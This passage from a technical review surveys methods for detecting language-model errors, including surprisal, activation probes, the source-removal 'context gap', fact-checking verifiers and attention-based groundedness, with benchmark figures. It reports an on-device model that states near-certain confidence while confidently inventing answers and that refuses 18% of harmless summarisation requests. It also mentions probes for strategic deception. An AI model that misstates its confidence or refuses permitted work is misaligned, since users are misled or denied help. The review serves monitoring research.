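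Those stricter cases give the clearest evidence about post-training. In instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average probability of the wrong first token rose from 0.31 in the smallest to 0.57 in the largest, and in Llama models from 0.33 to 0.49. In base models it stayed near 0.30 at every size. A probability of 0.31 is a surprisal of 1.17 nats, and 0.57 is 0.56 nats, so an alarm that goes off above 1.0 nat would catch only the first. Still, 0.57 is far from certainty, so a lower threshold would catch some of these errors but also cause more false alarms.

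Longer answers were harder to judge. In 500 full-sentence answers from a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, entropy peaked where the answer itself began, whether the answer was right or wrong. Around that point, the probability of the chosen token separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62.

### Counting confident errors

Yeom and colleagues did not require the wrong answer to be confident. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, did, and they counted only errors on questions that the model could otherwise answer. Each error had to meet three conditions:

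1. The model consistently answers the plain question correctly, both when it takes the most likely tokens and in five random samples.
2. It answers wrongly when a short introduction comes before the question.
3. Its certainty in the wrong answer exceeds a threshold.

One introduction imitates a child asking for help with a school project. The other describes two students taking a test, contains deliberate spelling mistakes, and tells the reader that guessing is better than leaving a blank. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its margin over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers and set each threshold to minimise the total number of confident errors and uncertain right answers.

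Between 10% and 40% of the errors that met the first two conditions also met the third. Instruction tuning raised the certainty of the errors. About 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. These thresholds correspond to surprisals of at most 0.69 and 0.11 nats. The certainty of errors was as high in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model as in the nine-billion-parameter one, or slightly higher.

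Simhi and colleagues found that the same questions tended to produce confident errors under both introductions, which random noise would not explain. For Llama on the TriviaQA questions, the two sets of errors overlapped by 27% when they measured certainty by probability, compared with 3.6% for randomly chosen sets of the same size.

The 10% to 40% range is a share of the errors that the introductions provoked on questions the model could answer, not an error rate for ordinary use. It leaves out confident errors due to missing or false knowledge. Simhi and colleagues also removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors because these might have been correct answers in another form. Still, the range shows that even a threshold chosen to best separate right from wrong answers can miss a substantial share of errors.

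Methods that withhold uncertain answers left many of these confident errors in place, and checking the diversity of repeated samples did worst. Simhi and colleagues report in the published version that a probe-based method handled them better than existing methods.

### An audit of Apple's on-device model

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audits the language model that Apple builds into its devices and makes available to outside developers. The model has about three billion parameters, and its interface returns only text. "Confident" here means that the model, when asked, rated its confidence at 80 or more out of 100.

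The model's mean stated confidence on factual questions was 98.8, and this confidence had an AUROC of 0.47 for separating right answers from wrong ones. About 68% of its answers were confident and wrong. On 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist, it confidently invented an answer 69% of the time. The three similar-sized models that Pandey and colleagues used for comparison did so 7% to 26% of the time.

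The model did much better when given a source. It had the highest share of grounded summaries of the four models, 86% as judged by a second language model, although it also refused to summarise 18% of harmless texts. It therefore invents facts confidently mainly when it has to rely on recall.

Pandey and colleagues then asked whether a reader could spot the errors. They took 3,019 confident short answers, of which 858 were right, and measured 15 features visible in the text, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. A classifier trained on all 15 reached an AUROC of 0.55, and a more flexible one reached 0.57. They describe these errors as harder to detect than those of any comparison model, but the AUROC they report for Gemma is slightly lower, at 0.54.

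A separate test compared four low-compute signals with agreement among five sampled answers. The hedge-to-verify ratio compares hedging language with checking language in the model's written reasoning. The combined signal uses both that ratio and the model's stated confidence.

| Signal | Extra answers needed | Factual questions (AUROC) | Mathematical reasoning (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | None | 0.529 | 0.519 |
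| Hedge-to-verify ratio | None | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Combined signal | None | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Response length | None | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Five-sample consistency | Five | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Length helped only with reasoning, where longer answers probably reflect harder problems. The hedge-to-verify ratio added nothing once Pandey and colleagues accounted for length.

Nobody outside Apple could measure surprisal or entropy on its model, so these results don't show that either would fail there. The consistency result suggests that they might help. If repeated samples disagree, the model must be spreading its probability over several answers, so an answer with a stated confidence of 99 can come from a very uncertain distribution. Many of the errors in the audit may therefore differ from those that Simhi and colleagues reported, which had high token probabilities.

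Besides requiring extra computation, checking consistency can reduce the number of correct answers. On 103 held-out factual questions, withholding answers when the samples disagreed cut confident errors from 57% to 5%, but the system then answered only 28% of the questions. That works out to 24 correct answers, compared with 44 for the model alone.

### How to train a probe

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token it keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, which each layer updates. A probe is usually a linear classifier that takes this vector from one layer, and training it involves these steps:

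1. Collect texts and label each one, for example 1 for an error and 0 for no error.
2. Run the model on every text without changing its weights, and record the vector at a chosen layer. Common choices are the vector at the last token or the average over all tokens.
3. Fit one weight for each number in the vector, plus a constant, so that the score is high for texts labelled 1 and low for texts labelled 0.
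4. Repeat for the other layers, and choose the layer that works best on examples left out of the fitting.

The usual form is logistic regression:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b)}}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation vector, rescaled so that each entry has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, $\mathbf{w}$ is the vector of weights, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose the activation vector has only three entries, 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, with weights of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.6 and a constant of −0.5. The weighted sum plus the constant is 1.2, and the probe outputs 0.77. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but the probe still needs far less computation than the model uses to produce one token.

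A probe's output estimates how likely the label is, given the activation, so its meaning depends on the labels used in training. A probe trained on false answers to trivia questions estimates something different from one trained on sentences that a medical record doesn't support.

### Detecting an error without predicting its effect

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted the errors themselves. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and wrote out the earlier steps as if the model had already answered them. In some versions they replaced one result with a wrong one, for instance by adding 1, multiplying by 10 or using the wrong unit. They labeled clean versions 0 and corrupted versions 1, and the probe had to distinguish the two using the model's activations.

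For comparison, Goel and colleagues calculated six surprise signals from the tokens the model then generated:

- the highest entropy at any token
- the mean entropy
- the mean entropy over the first 20 tokens
- the lowest probability of any top-ranked token
- the mean margin between the top two tokens
- the mean surprisal

They tested four models, one of them also in a mode that writes out extended reasoning.

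| AUROC | Probe detects the inserted error | Best surprise signal detects it | Probe predicts a wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, extended reasoning | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The probe detected the inserted errors almost perfectly, but its score did not indicate which of them would lead to a wrong final answer. Outside the extended-reasoning mode, none of the replies contained hedging language. When Goel and colleagues asked the models for a confidence score, they almost always gave extreme values, and the error rates at the two extremes were indistinguishable.

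The comparison with surprise is less favourable to probes than it looks. The surprise signals covered only what the model wrote after the error, not the wrong number itself, whose surprisal might have been high. The highest entropy also had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on the two Llama models, which is what a score that never varies would produce. In extended-reasoning mode the AUROC fell to 0.308, meaning that entropy tended to be lower after an error than in clean text, so an alarm for high entropy would go off more often on clean text.

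A surprise signal sometimes predicted wrong final answers better than the probe did. On Llama-3.1-8B, a narrow margin between the top two tokens had an AUROC of 0.621, compared with 0.53 for the probe. These figures are uncertain because an error counted as harmful only if the model solved the clean version of a problem and failed the corrupted one, and outside extended-reasoning mode the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems.

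### A probe for errors that confidence misses

A probe could do well simply by reconstructing the model's output confidence, which a monitor can get more easily from the probabilities. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, designed labels to exclude this possibility. The models processed Wikipedia text, and Carmichael calculated the surprisal of each actual next word. A regression then predicted that surprisal from two quantities, the probability of the model's top-ranked token and the length of the activation vector. The label was 1 if the actual surprisal exceeded the prediction:

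$$y_t = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad s_t > \beta_0 + \beta_1\, p_t^{(1)} + \beta_2\, \lVert \mathbf{h}_t \rVert$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the activation vector, and the $\beta$ values come from the regression. Suppose the top-ranked token has a probability of 0.9 at two places, and the regression predicts a surprisal of 0.4 nats for both. At the first place, the next token is the top-ranked one, so its surprisal is 0.11 nats and the label is 0. At the second, the next token has a probability of 0.01, so its surprisal is 4.6 nats and the label is 1. The probe has to tell these places apart even though the model was equally confident at both.

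An ordinary probe mostly detects confidence. Carmichael used rank correlation, which measures how similarly two scores order the same tokens. In the small GPT-2 model, the correlation between probe score and surprisal fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after removing the effect of confidence and vector length. Across 14 models, the same adjustment removed an average of 60% of the correlation. Also removing the effect of entropy lowered the correlation to 0.211 in GPT-2 and from 0.240 to 0.103 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A monitor that already uses entropy would therefore gain much less from the probe than the raw correlations suggest.

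The remaining signal varied widely between models. In Pythia, a family of models trained in nearly the same way at different sizes, most had a remaining correlation of 0.21 to 0.38, but the three with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had about 0.10. Llama 3.2 1B had 0.286, while the 3B version had 0.091. More elaborate probes did not recover the missing signal. Instruction tuning had little effect on the readings in most of the models tested, so the sharpening that Yeom and colleagues found in the output probabilities doesn't seem to remove the remaining signal.

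The difference depends on training as well as architecture, the cause named in the title of Carmichael's paper. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same vector size, yet their correlations were 0.313 and 0.093. Pythia 1.4B, one of the models with little signal at the end of training, had a correlation of 0.314 early on and 0.214 almost halfway through. A developer would have to test the model and version in use.

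Carmichael then applied probes trained on Wikipedia to questions about text passages (SQuAD), medicine (MedQA) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). For each of three models on each task, the probe and output confidence each flagged 20% of the answers. The answers flagged only by the probe contained 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors in seven of the nine model-task combinations, and 6.6% and 4.1% in the other two, both with Phi-3 Mini.

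Random flags could produce similar numbers. If checking confidence flags 35 of 100 errors, flagging 20% of all answers at random would catch about 13 of the other 65. Carmichael calculated a random baseline only for GPT-2's predictions of ordinary text, where the probe reached 14.9% and the baseline was 13.0%. On the same kind of text, the two Llama models with almost no readable signal still reached about 12%. Without a baseline for the nine combinations, the figures do not show that the probe beat chance.

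The probe did poorly on the test closest to the allergy sentence in Mr Lee's summary. Its AUROC on confident, fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA was between 0.50 and 0.57 for the three models. The probe had learned which words in ordinary text are unexpectedly hard to predict, and a widely repeated falsehood is easy to predict.

### Whether a probe has learned something else

A probe uses any difference between the two groups of training examples, even one unrelated to the error itself. It can score well by recognising obscure people if most of the errors concern them, or by tracking position if errors cluster late in long answers. Carmichael cites a study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) whose probes for strategic deception had AUROCs of at least 0.96, but sometimes gave high scores to text that was merely about deception.

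Goel and colleagues compared clean and corrupted versions of the same problem. The versions share a question, a topic and a structure, so a probe can't separate them by recognising hard problems. Keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the split between training and test data changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. They also trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 whichever kind they left out, even for results that were wrong by just 1.

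But the two versions still contain different numbers, and one result suggests that this difference helps the probe. At layer 0, before the network has combined information from different tokens, a probe on the average vector already had an AUROC of about 0.91. The average at that layer mainly reflects which tokens are in the text. Goel and colleagues infer that the signal comes from the model's computation, because a probe on the last token alone scored 0.500 at layer 0. However, it would also score 0.500 if both versions ended with the same token. The last-token score rises by about 0.4 at the next layer, where the network can first use information from earlier tokens, and that information could include the same clues from the numbers. The test on unseen kinds of error is good evidence that the probe did not just memorise patterns for each kind, but a comparison with a classifier given only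 the text's numbers would show how much the activations add.

Difficulty is a more serious concern for Carmichael's probe. The probe was trained on Wikipedia, but its remaining correlation on Python code was 0.539, almost twice its value on Wikipedia. Carmichael suggests that it detects the structural difficulty of tasks such as closing brackets and completing function signatures. Detecting this difficulty helps find places where a model may predict badly, but it is different from detecting a false claim.

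Carmichael also tested other explanations, including how common a token is and how typical its activation is. Together with confidence and entropy, these accounted for about 67% of the probe's raw signal. The explanations tested did not include position in the text. A direct test of position would compare right and wrong statements at the same position, as Snel and Oh did for surprise signals, or check whether the probe beats a classifier that receives only position, length and topic.

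## Measuring groundedness by removing the source

The stock phrase "He has no known drug allergies" would be nearly as probable in Mr Lee's summary if the model had not been given his record. A monitor can check this by removing the record and recalculating the sentence's probability. The smaller the drop, the less the record influenced the sentence.

### The context gap

The test works on text that already exists and leaves its wording unchanged:

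1. Run a language model (the scorer) over the question, the source and the answer, and record the log-probability of every token in the answer.
2. Delete the source and run the scorer again over the question and the same answer.
3. For each sentence, subtract the mean log-probability without the source from the mean with it.

The result is the context gap:

$$\text{gap}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y}\left[\ln P(y_t \mid q, c, y_{<t}) - \ln P(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})\right]$$

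Here $y$ is the sentence, $|y|$ its number of tokens, $q$ the question or instruction, $c$ the source, and $y_{<t}$ everything in the answer before token $t$. The gap equals the sentence's mean surprisal without the source minus its mean surprisal with it. A small gap triggers the alarm. Because the scorer generates no text, it can process all the answer's tokens in parallel, which is much faster than generating them.

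The gap is closely related to pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were independent. For a response $r$ and a document $d$, given the conversation so far $h$, it is

$$\text{PMI}(r, d \mid h) = \ln\frac{P(r, d \mid h)}{P(r \mid h)\,P(d \mid h)} = \ln\frac{P(r \mid d, h)}{P(r \mid h)}$$

The second form follows because $P(r, d \mid h)$ equals $P(r \mid d, h)\,P(d \mid h)$, so the probability of the document cancels. This leaves the response's total log-probability with the document minus its total without it. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the context gap. A ten-token sentence with a gap of 1.2 nats has a pointwise mutual information of 12 nats, so the source makes the whole sentence about 160,000 times more probable, and each token about 3.3 times more probable on average.

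### Scoring the clinical summary again

The surprisals with the record are the same as before. Those without it are also invented.

| Sentence | Does the record support it? | Surprisal with the record | Surprisal without it | Gap | Alarm (gap below 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The patient has atrial fibrillation." | No | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | No |
| 2. "He takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily." | Yes | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | No |
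| 3. "He has no known drug allergies." | No | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 4. "Anticoagulation began in early spring." | Yes | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.1 | No |

The alarm correctly flags sentence 3 and raises no false alarms. Sentence 4, which set off the surprise alarm, now passes. Its odd wording makes it improbable with or without the record, so the subtraction removes most of that effect.

The method misses sentence 1, which has the largest gap of the four. The record gives no diagnosis, but the word "apixaban" strongly suggests atrial fibrillation, so removing the record makes the diagnosis much less probable. Any threshold high enough to catch sentence 1 would flag the whole summary. The AUROC is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for mean surprisal.

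Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of attribution in *ContextCite*, and the distinction explains this miss. Contributive attribution identifies the parts of a source that caused a model to write a statement, while corroborative attribution identifies the parts that support it. "Apixaban" contributed to sentence 1 but did not support it. The context gap measures contribution, so an alarm that uses it relies on contribution and support usually occurring together.

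### Removing one passage at a time

The gap doesn't show which part of the source a sentence depends on. To find out, a monitor can remove one passage at a time and see which removal lowers the sentence's probability most. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, calculates this leave-one-out drop alongside the gap:

$$\text{drop}(y) = \max_k \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y}\left[\ln P(y_t \mid q, c, y_{<t}) - \ln P(y_t \mid q, c \setminus s_k, y_{<t})\right]$$

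Here $c \setminus s_k$ is the source without passage $s_k$. The passage whose removal causes the largest drop is a candidate citation, which a reviewer can read next to the sentence. A source with $K$ passages takes $K+2$ runs of the scorer, compared with two for the gap alone. Removing a passage also shortens the prompt and moves the text after it, so part of a drop can be unrelated to the passage's content.

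One run per passage takes a lot of computation for long sources. ContextCite needs fewer runs because it removes random subsets of the source's sentences. A linear regression then estimates how much each sentence adds to the statement's probability. The regression favours solutions in which most sentences have no effect, because a statement usually depends on only a few of them. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a source of 98 sentences. *AttriBoT* (2024) saves computation by running a smaller model in place of the original, although smaller models reproduce the original's scores less accurately.

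### Earlier versions of the test

Researchers have scored whole summaries and answers this way since at least 2021. Their versions differ in what they remove and which words they count.

*Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2021) introduced a score called CoCo, which masks only the relevant parts of the source and averages the resulting change in probability over key words such as nouns and verbs. It leaves out function words because they are probable with or without the source and would dominate the average. With an empty source, a summarisation model can give almost zero probability to every token, because its training included no such inputs. Current chat models often receive prompts without documents, so they should handle a missing source better.

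Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, scored replies in conversations about a document. Their score, PMI-Faith, had an AUROC of 0.907 when they kept the earlier conversation in the prompt for both runs, with and without the document, and 0.861 when they left the conversation out.

Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *ConSens*, compare an answer's perplexity without the source, $P_E$, and with it, $P_C$. They ignore function words and words from the question, and rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1:

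$$\text{ConSens} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-r}} - 1, \qquad r = \ln\frac{P_E}{P_C}$$

In their example, the question is what David Baker is known for, and the answer calls him a biochemist and computational biologist. A passage about his work on proteins gives a score of 0.91, and an irrelevant nonsense sentence gives −0.10. A passage about a footballer named David Baker gives −0.94, because it makes the answer much less probable than it is with no passage.

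ConSens had an AUROC of 0.92 for distinguishing answers ChatGPT wrote with a Wikipedia excerpt from answers it wrote without one. This is easier than finding a single unsupported sentence in an answer that otherwise follows its source.

### Earlier sentences stay visible

Deleting the source leaves the earlier sentences of the answer in place. When the scorer reaches sentence 4 of the summary without the record, it still has sentence 2, which names apixaban and the dose. This makes "anticoagulation" easier to predict than it would be with no information about Mr Lee, so the gap of 1.1 understates how much the sentence depends on the record. If the summary ended by repeating the dose, the repetition would be highly probable with or without the record. Its gap would be close to zero, and the alarm would flag a supported sentence.

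An earlier error can have the same effect. The unsupported diagnosis in sentence 1 is still in the prompt when the scorer reaches sentence 2. That diagnosis makes apixaban easier to predict without the record, which shrinks the gap for sentence 2 even though sentence 2 is correct.

*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in answers that reason step by step, where facts from the source appear early and later steps build on them. Its detector compares a model's activations with and without the source, and separates the source's direct influence on a token from its influence through earlier parts of the answer. Deleting the earlier sentences as well would be simpler, but it could remove the name that a later "He" refers to.

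### How verifiers check support

Verifiers compare a sentence with the source to test directly whether the source supports it. They are the standard that any groundedness signal has to be measured against.

An entailment model, or natural language inference model, estimates the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Mr Lee's record implies that he takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily and contradicts a claim that he takes 10 mg. It neither implies nor contradicts the claim that he has atrial fibrillation, so that claim counts as unsupported. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recommends entailment scores for banks, where regulators expect a validation method that people can explain.

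Most training data for entailment models lack the complexity of real summaries, in which one sentence may combine several facts from different places. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents a fact-checker with 770 million parameters that learned partly from artificial examples of this kind. One of its two methods for making them has five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim written by a person into simple facts.
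2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences, which gives an example of a supported claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences. If the fact no longer follows from what remains, this gives an example of an unsupported claim.
5. The researchers merge subsets of the facts into further claims and pair these with the documents. This gives more examples of both kinds, because a document with a sentence missing still supports claims that leave out the affected fact.

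MiniCheck reads a document and a claim and outputs a score, usually with a threshold of 0.5. With supported and unsupported claims weighted equally, its average accuracy on ten datasets was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Later general models have not done much better. Averaging the results in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) over eleven datasets gives about 86 for MiniCheck, 84 for GPT-4o and 87 for o3-mini.

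An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to check a claim. A typical prompt, from *ThinknCheck* (2026), contains a document, a claim, and instructions to rely only on facts in the document and answer "YES" or "NO". A monitor that can read the judge's probabilities can use the probability of "YES" as a score. Sudjianto and colleagues warn that a judge may share the misconceptions of the model it evaluates.

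The gap misses sentence 1, but a good verifier should reject it because the record contains no diagnosis. Sentence 4 is harder to judge because it follows from the record only for a reader who knows that apixaban is an anticoagulant. A verifier that relies strictly on the document might reject it.

### How well the gap finds unsupported sentences

Bouke tested the gap and several verifiers on the same sentences from three datasets:

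- **RAGTruth** covers summaries, descriptions of businesses and answers to questions. Bouke sampled 600 responses, half of them with at least one unsupported passage. They contained 4,191 sentences, of which 534 were unsupported.
- **TofuEval** contributed 884 summaries of 50 meetings.
- **RAGBench** contributed 598 short answers to factual questions.

All the sentences about a document went into the same set, either development or test, so a trained detector could not benefit from having seen a test document during training. The scorers were six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, none of which had written the answers. According to *LUMINA* (2025), the RAGTruth answers came from six models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4. Those models are now old, and current ones may make different errors.

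The gap beat perplexity with every scorer, by 0.056 to 0.120 in AUROC on RAGTruth. Its AUROC there ranged from 0.717 to 0.745, compared with 0.597 to 0.666 for perplexity and about 0.55 for length. The largest scorer did best, but only by about 0.03, so a small model provides most of the signal.

Adding the leave-one-out runs helped little. With the 14-billion-parameter scorer, the gap alone reached 0.745, a classifier trained on six measures from both kinds of removal reached 0.763, and adding perplexity and length raised that to 0.773. The extra runs are more useful for finding evidence. Three annotators read the passages whose removal caused the largest drops for 120 supported sentences. They judged that 58% of the passages fully supported the sentence and 82.5% supported it at least in part.

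Earlier scores such as ConSens give one value to a whole answer. Bouke measured what this loses by giving every sentence the average gap of its answer:

| AUROC for finding unsupported sentences | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence's own gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| The answer's average gap | 0.690 | 0.668 | 0.535 |

Sentence scores also helped identify answers with at least one unsupported sentence. Ranking RAGTruth answers by their lowest sentence gap gave an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.736 for the average gap. On TofuEval the figures were 0.697 and 0.608. The difference was not statistically significant on RAGBench, or on RAGTruth with the smaller scorers.

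Bouke attributes the low result on RAGBench to answers that the scorer already knows from training. If the scorer can produce a fact without the passage, removing the passage changes little, so a supported sentence looks unsupported. The question format doesn't explain the result, because the trained combination did at least as well on RAGTruth's questions as on its other tasks. But the memory explanation is not established, because Bouke also cut long sources to 1,800 tokens, which removed some text in 23.4% of the RAGBench cases, and the verifiers did poorly on this dataset too.

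### Comparison with verifiers

The next table gives each verifier's best result. The trained combination is the classifier that also uses perplexity and length.

| AUROC | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Trained combination | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| AlignScore (trained fact-checker) | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
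| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| LLM judge with 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The judge did best on all three datasets. MiniCheck was second on RAGTruth and TofuEval, where it did clearly better than the gap. The entailment model and ContextCite performed similarly to the gap on RAGTruth, and the trained combination significantly outperformed both.

The main argument for the gap is that it needs little computation. Bouke estimated the billions of arithmetic operations (GFLOPs) that each method uses per sentence:

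| Method | GFLOPs per sentence | AUROC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, scorer with 1.5 billion parameters | 429 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck, reading the whole source | 717 | 0.831 |
| Trained combination, scorer with 14 billion parameters | 17,897 | 0.773 |
| LLM judge with 14 billion parameters | 20,376 | 0.853 |

Computing the gap on the small scorer takes about one forty-seventh as much computation as running the judge. MiniCheck takes only 1.7 times as much as the gap and is far more accurate, so computation alone is a weak reason to prefer the gap where MiniCheck works well. The gap also needs no separately trained verifier, and needs labelled examples only to set its threshold. That could help in specialised fields or in other languages, since MiniCheck was trained only in English. But all three of Bouke's datasets are also in English, so they don't test whether the gap would do better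 in other languages.

A monitor could also use both a verifier and the removal measures. Bouke trained classifiers that combined each verifier's score with the six removal measures. On RAGTruth, this raised AUROC from 0.721 to 0.793 for the entailment model and from 0.736 to 0.765 for ContextCite. When AlignScore and MiniCheck read the source one passage at a time, it raised AUROC from 0.765 to 0.815 for AlignScore and from 0.792 to 0.832 for MiniCheck. Adding perplexity and length instead of the removal measures improved these four results much less.

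Adding the removal measures did not improve the two strongest verifiers. MiniCheck reading the whole source stayed at about 0.83, and the judge went from 0.853 to 0.844, a difference within the margin of error. On TofuEval, adding the measures lowered the judge's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.851. On RAGBench, no verifier improved significantly. The measures may mainly replace information that a verifier loses by reading the source in pieces, since they brought passage-by-passage MiniCheck up to the level it reaches with the whole source.

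These AUROC figures don't show how many alarms would be false in practice, which also depends on how rare unsupported sentences are.

### Where the gap gives the wrong answer

A scorer's knowledge from training can make a supported sentence look unsupported. Suppose an answer states that apixaban is an anticoagulant, and the source, a leaflet about apixaban, supports this. A scorer that learned this fact in training gives the sentence a high probability even without the leaflet, so the gap between the probabilities with and without the leaflet is small.

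*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removing documents can show if a claim came from them or from the model's own knowledge. Across six models, removing all the documents gave an AUROC of 0.619 to 0.751, and removing one at a time gave 0.541 to 0.667. ContextCite scored 0.507 on one model, no better than chance, even with 64 runs per claim. When the evidence is redundant, a model can still produce the claim from the remaining documents or from training, so a small drop is weak evidence of where the claim came from.

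Duplicated evidence mainly affects the leave-one-out drop. If Mr Lee's dose appears in both a medication list and a discharge letter, removing either one leaves the other, and the drop is small. The gap avoids this because it removes both. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured the effect of duplicates on a filter for questions about long visual documents. The filter masks parts of a page one at a time and discards questions for which no single part clearly accounts for the answer. It kept 68% of the questions whose fact appeared once and 37% of those whose fact had a copy. A claim that draws on several passages can have the same problem, because no single removal takes away all its support.

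Topic priming causes the opposite error, as it did with sentence 1. Text that makes a subject likely also makes false or unsupported statements about it more likely, so those statements can have large gaps. This is a particular concern in medicine, where a drug or test result often suggests a diagnosis without establishing it.

A wrong source also produces a large gap, so a summary that copied a wrong dose from Mr Lee's record would pass both this check and a verifier. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) shows how closely a model can follow its context. A model instructed to answer only from its context received true but irrelevant passages with each question. It declined to answer in all 147 attempts, although it answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no context and a different instruction. A model that follows its context this strictly is also likely to repeat an error in it.

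### When the check runs, and on which model

The gap is an average over a sentence, so the monitor can calculate it only once the sentence is complete. Later text doesn't affect the probabilities of earlier tokens, so the monitor can check each sentence while the model writes the next one. If the model that wrote the answer also scores it, the probabilities with the source are already available from generation, and the only extra run is the one without the source.

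Researchers can also compare probabilities at every token, but they have mostly done this to change the output. Nandwani and colleagues choose each token by a weighted sum of its log-probability and its pointwise mutual information with the document. This sometimes favoured words from the document that made the output ungrammatical, so they allow only tokens that are already fairly probable. *Grounded Decoding* (2026) blends the probabilities from two different prompts, so it has to run both in step on the same partial answer.

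The scorer doesn't have to be the model that wrote the answer. As with surprisal, a hospital that buys summaries as plain text can calculate the gap by running a small open model on its own computers. Vankov and colleagues found that scorers with one billion and 70 billion parameters both had an AUROC of 0.92 on their Wikipedia test.

A separate scorer measures how much its own predictions depend on the record, which may differ from how the hosted model used it. The gap between the scorer's predictions with and without the record would be small if the hosted model took a fact from the record that the scorer had already learned in training. The gap would still be large if the hosted model produced the right dose without using the record. Determining what the hosted model relied on requires access to that model, either to rerun it without the source or to read its attention and other internal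 activity.

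## Measuring groundedness inside the model

The context gap measures how a model's output changes when the source is removed. Anyone who runs the model can also read its activations and estimate how much of each token came from the source and how much from training.

### The two routes to a token

Each layer adds to a token's running vector, the residual stream, in two steps. The attention block acts first and brings in information from other positions. Each of its many heads gives every token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and then adds a mixture of information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. When the model writes "apixaban" in Mr Lee's summary, a head may put most of its weight on "apixaban" in the record. Some heads, called copying heads, tend to raise the probability of whatever token they attend to.

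A feed-forward network then transforms the vector without using information from any other position. Researchers often describe these networks as stores of associations learned in training. If the vector matches a learned pattern, the network adds the associated information to it. For example, if the vector represents apixaban, the network might add "anticoagulant".

The two routes overlap because training also determined where each attention head attends and what it copies, and a feed-forward network works on a vector that already contains information from the source. A large feed-forward contribution can therefore come from interpreting the source as well as from recall.

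Several methods measure these contributions with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector into token probabilities as if the model stopped at that layer. If "anticoagulant" has a probability of 0.05 before a feed-forward network and 0.40 after it, the network raised the probability by 0.35.

### Attention on the source

Lookback Lens, a method from 2024, uses only the attention weights. For each head, it compares the average weight on a token of the prompt with the average weight on a token of the answer so far:

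$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{prompt}}}{A_{\text{prompt}} + A_{\text{answer}}}$$

Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens with a combined attention weight of 0.8, and the answer has 10 tokens with a combined weight of 0.2. The averages per token are 0.04 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.02), or 0.67. A linear classifier takes each head's ratio, averaged over a passage, and learns from labelled examples which patterns accompany unsupported text. The model calculates the attention weights anyway, so the method needs no second run.

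Attention shows which text a head drew on, but the model can still misuse that text. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) examined answers in which Llama2-7B had hallucinated despite having an accurate source. For each answer, the study identified the passage that received the most attention while the model wrote the unsupported words. GPT-4o judged that passage enough to expose the error in 77.5% of cases. The model had usually attended to the right information and then lost or overridden it.

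### Weighing the source against stored knowledge

ReDeEP therefore checks whether information from the source is still present in the result and compares this with the contribution of the feed-forward networks. It calculates two scores for each token $t$.

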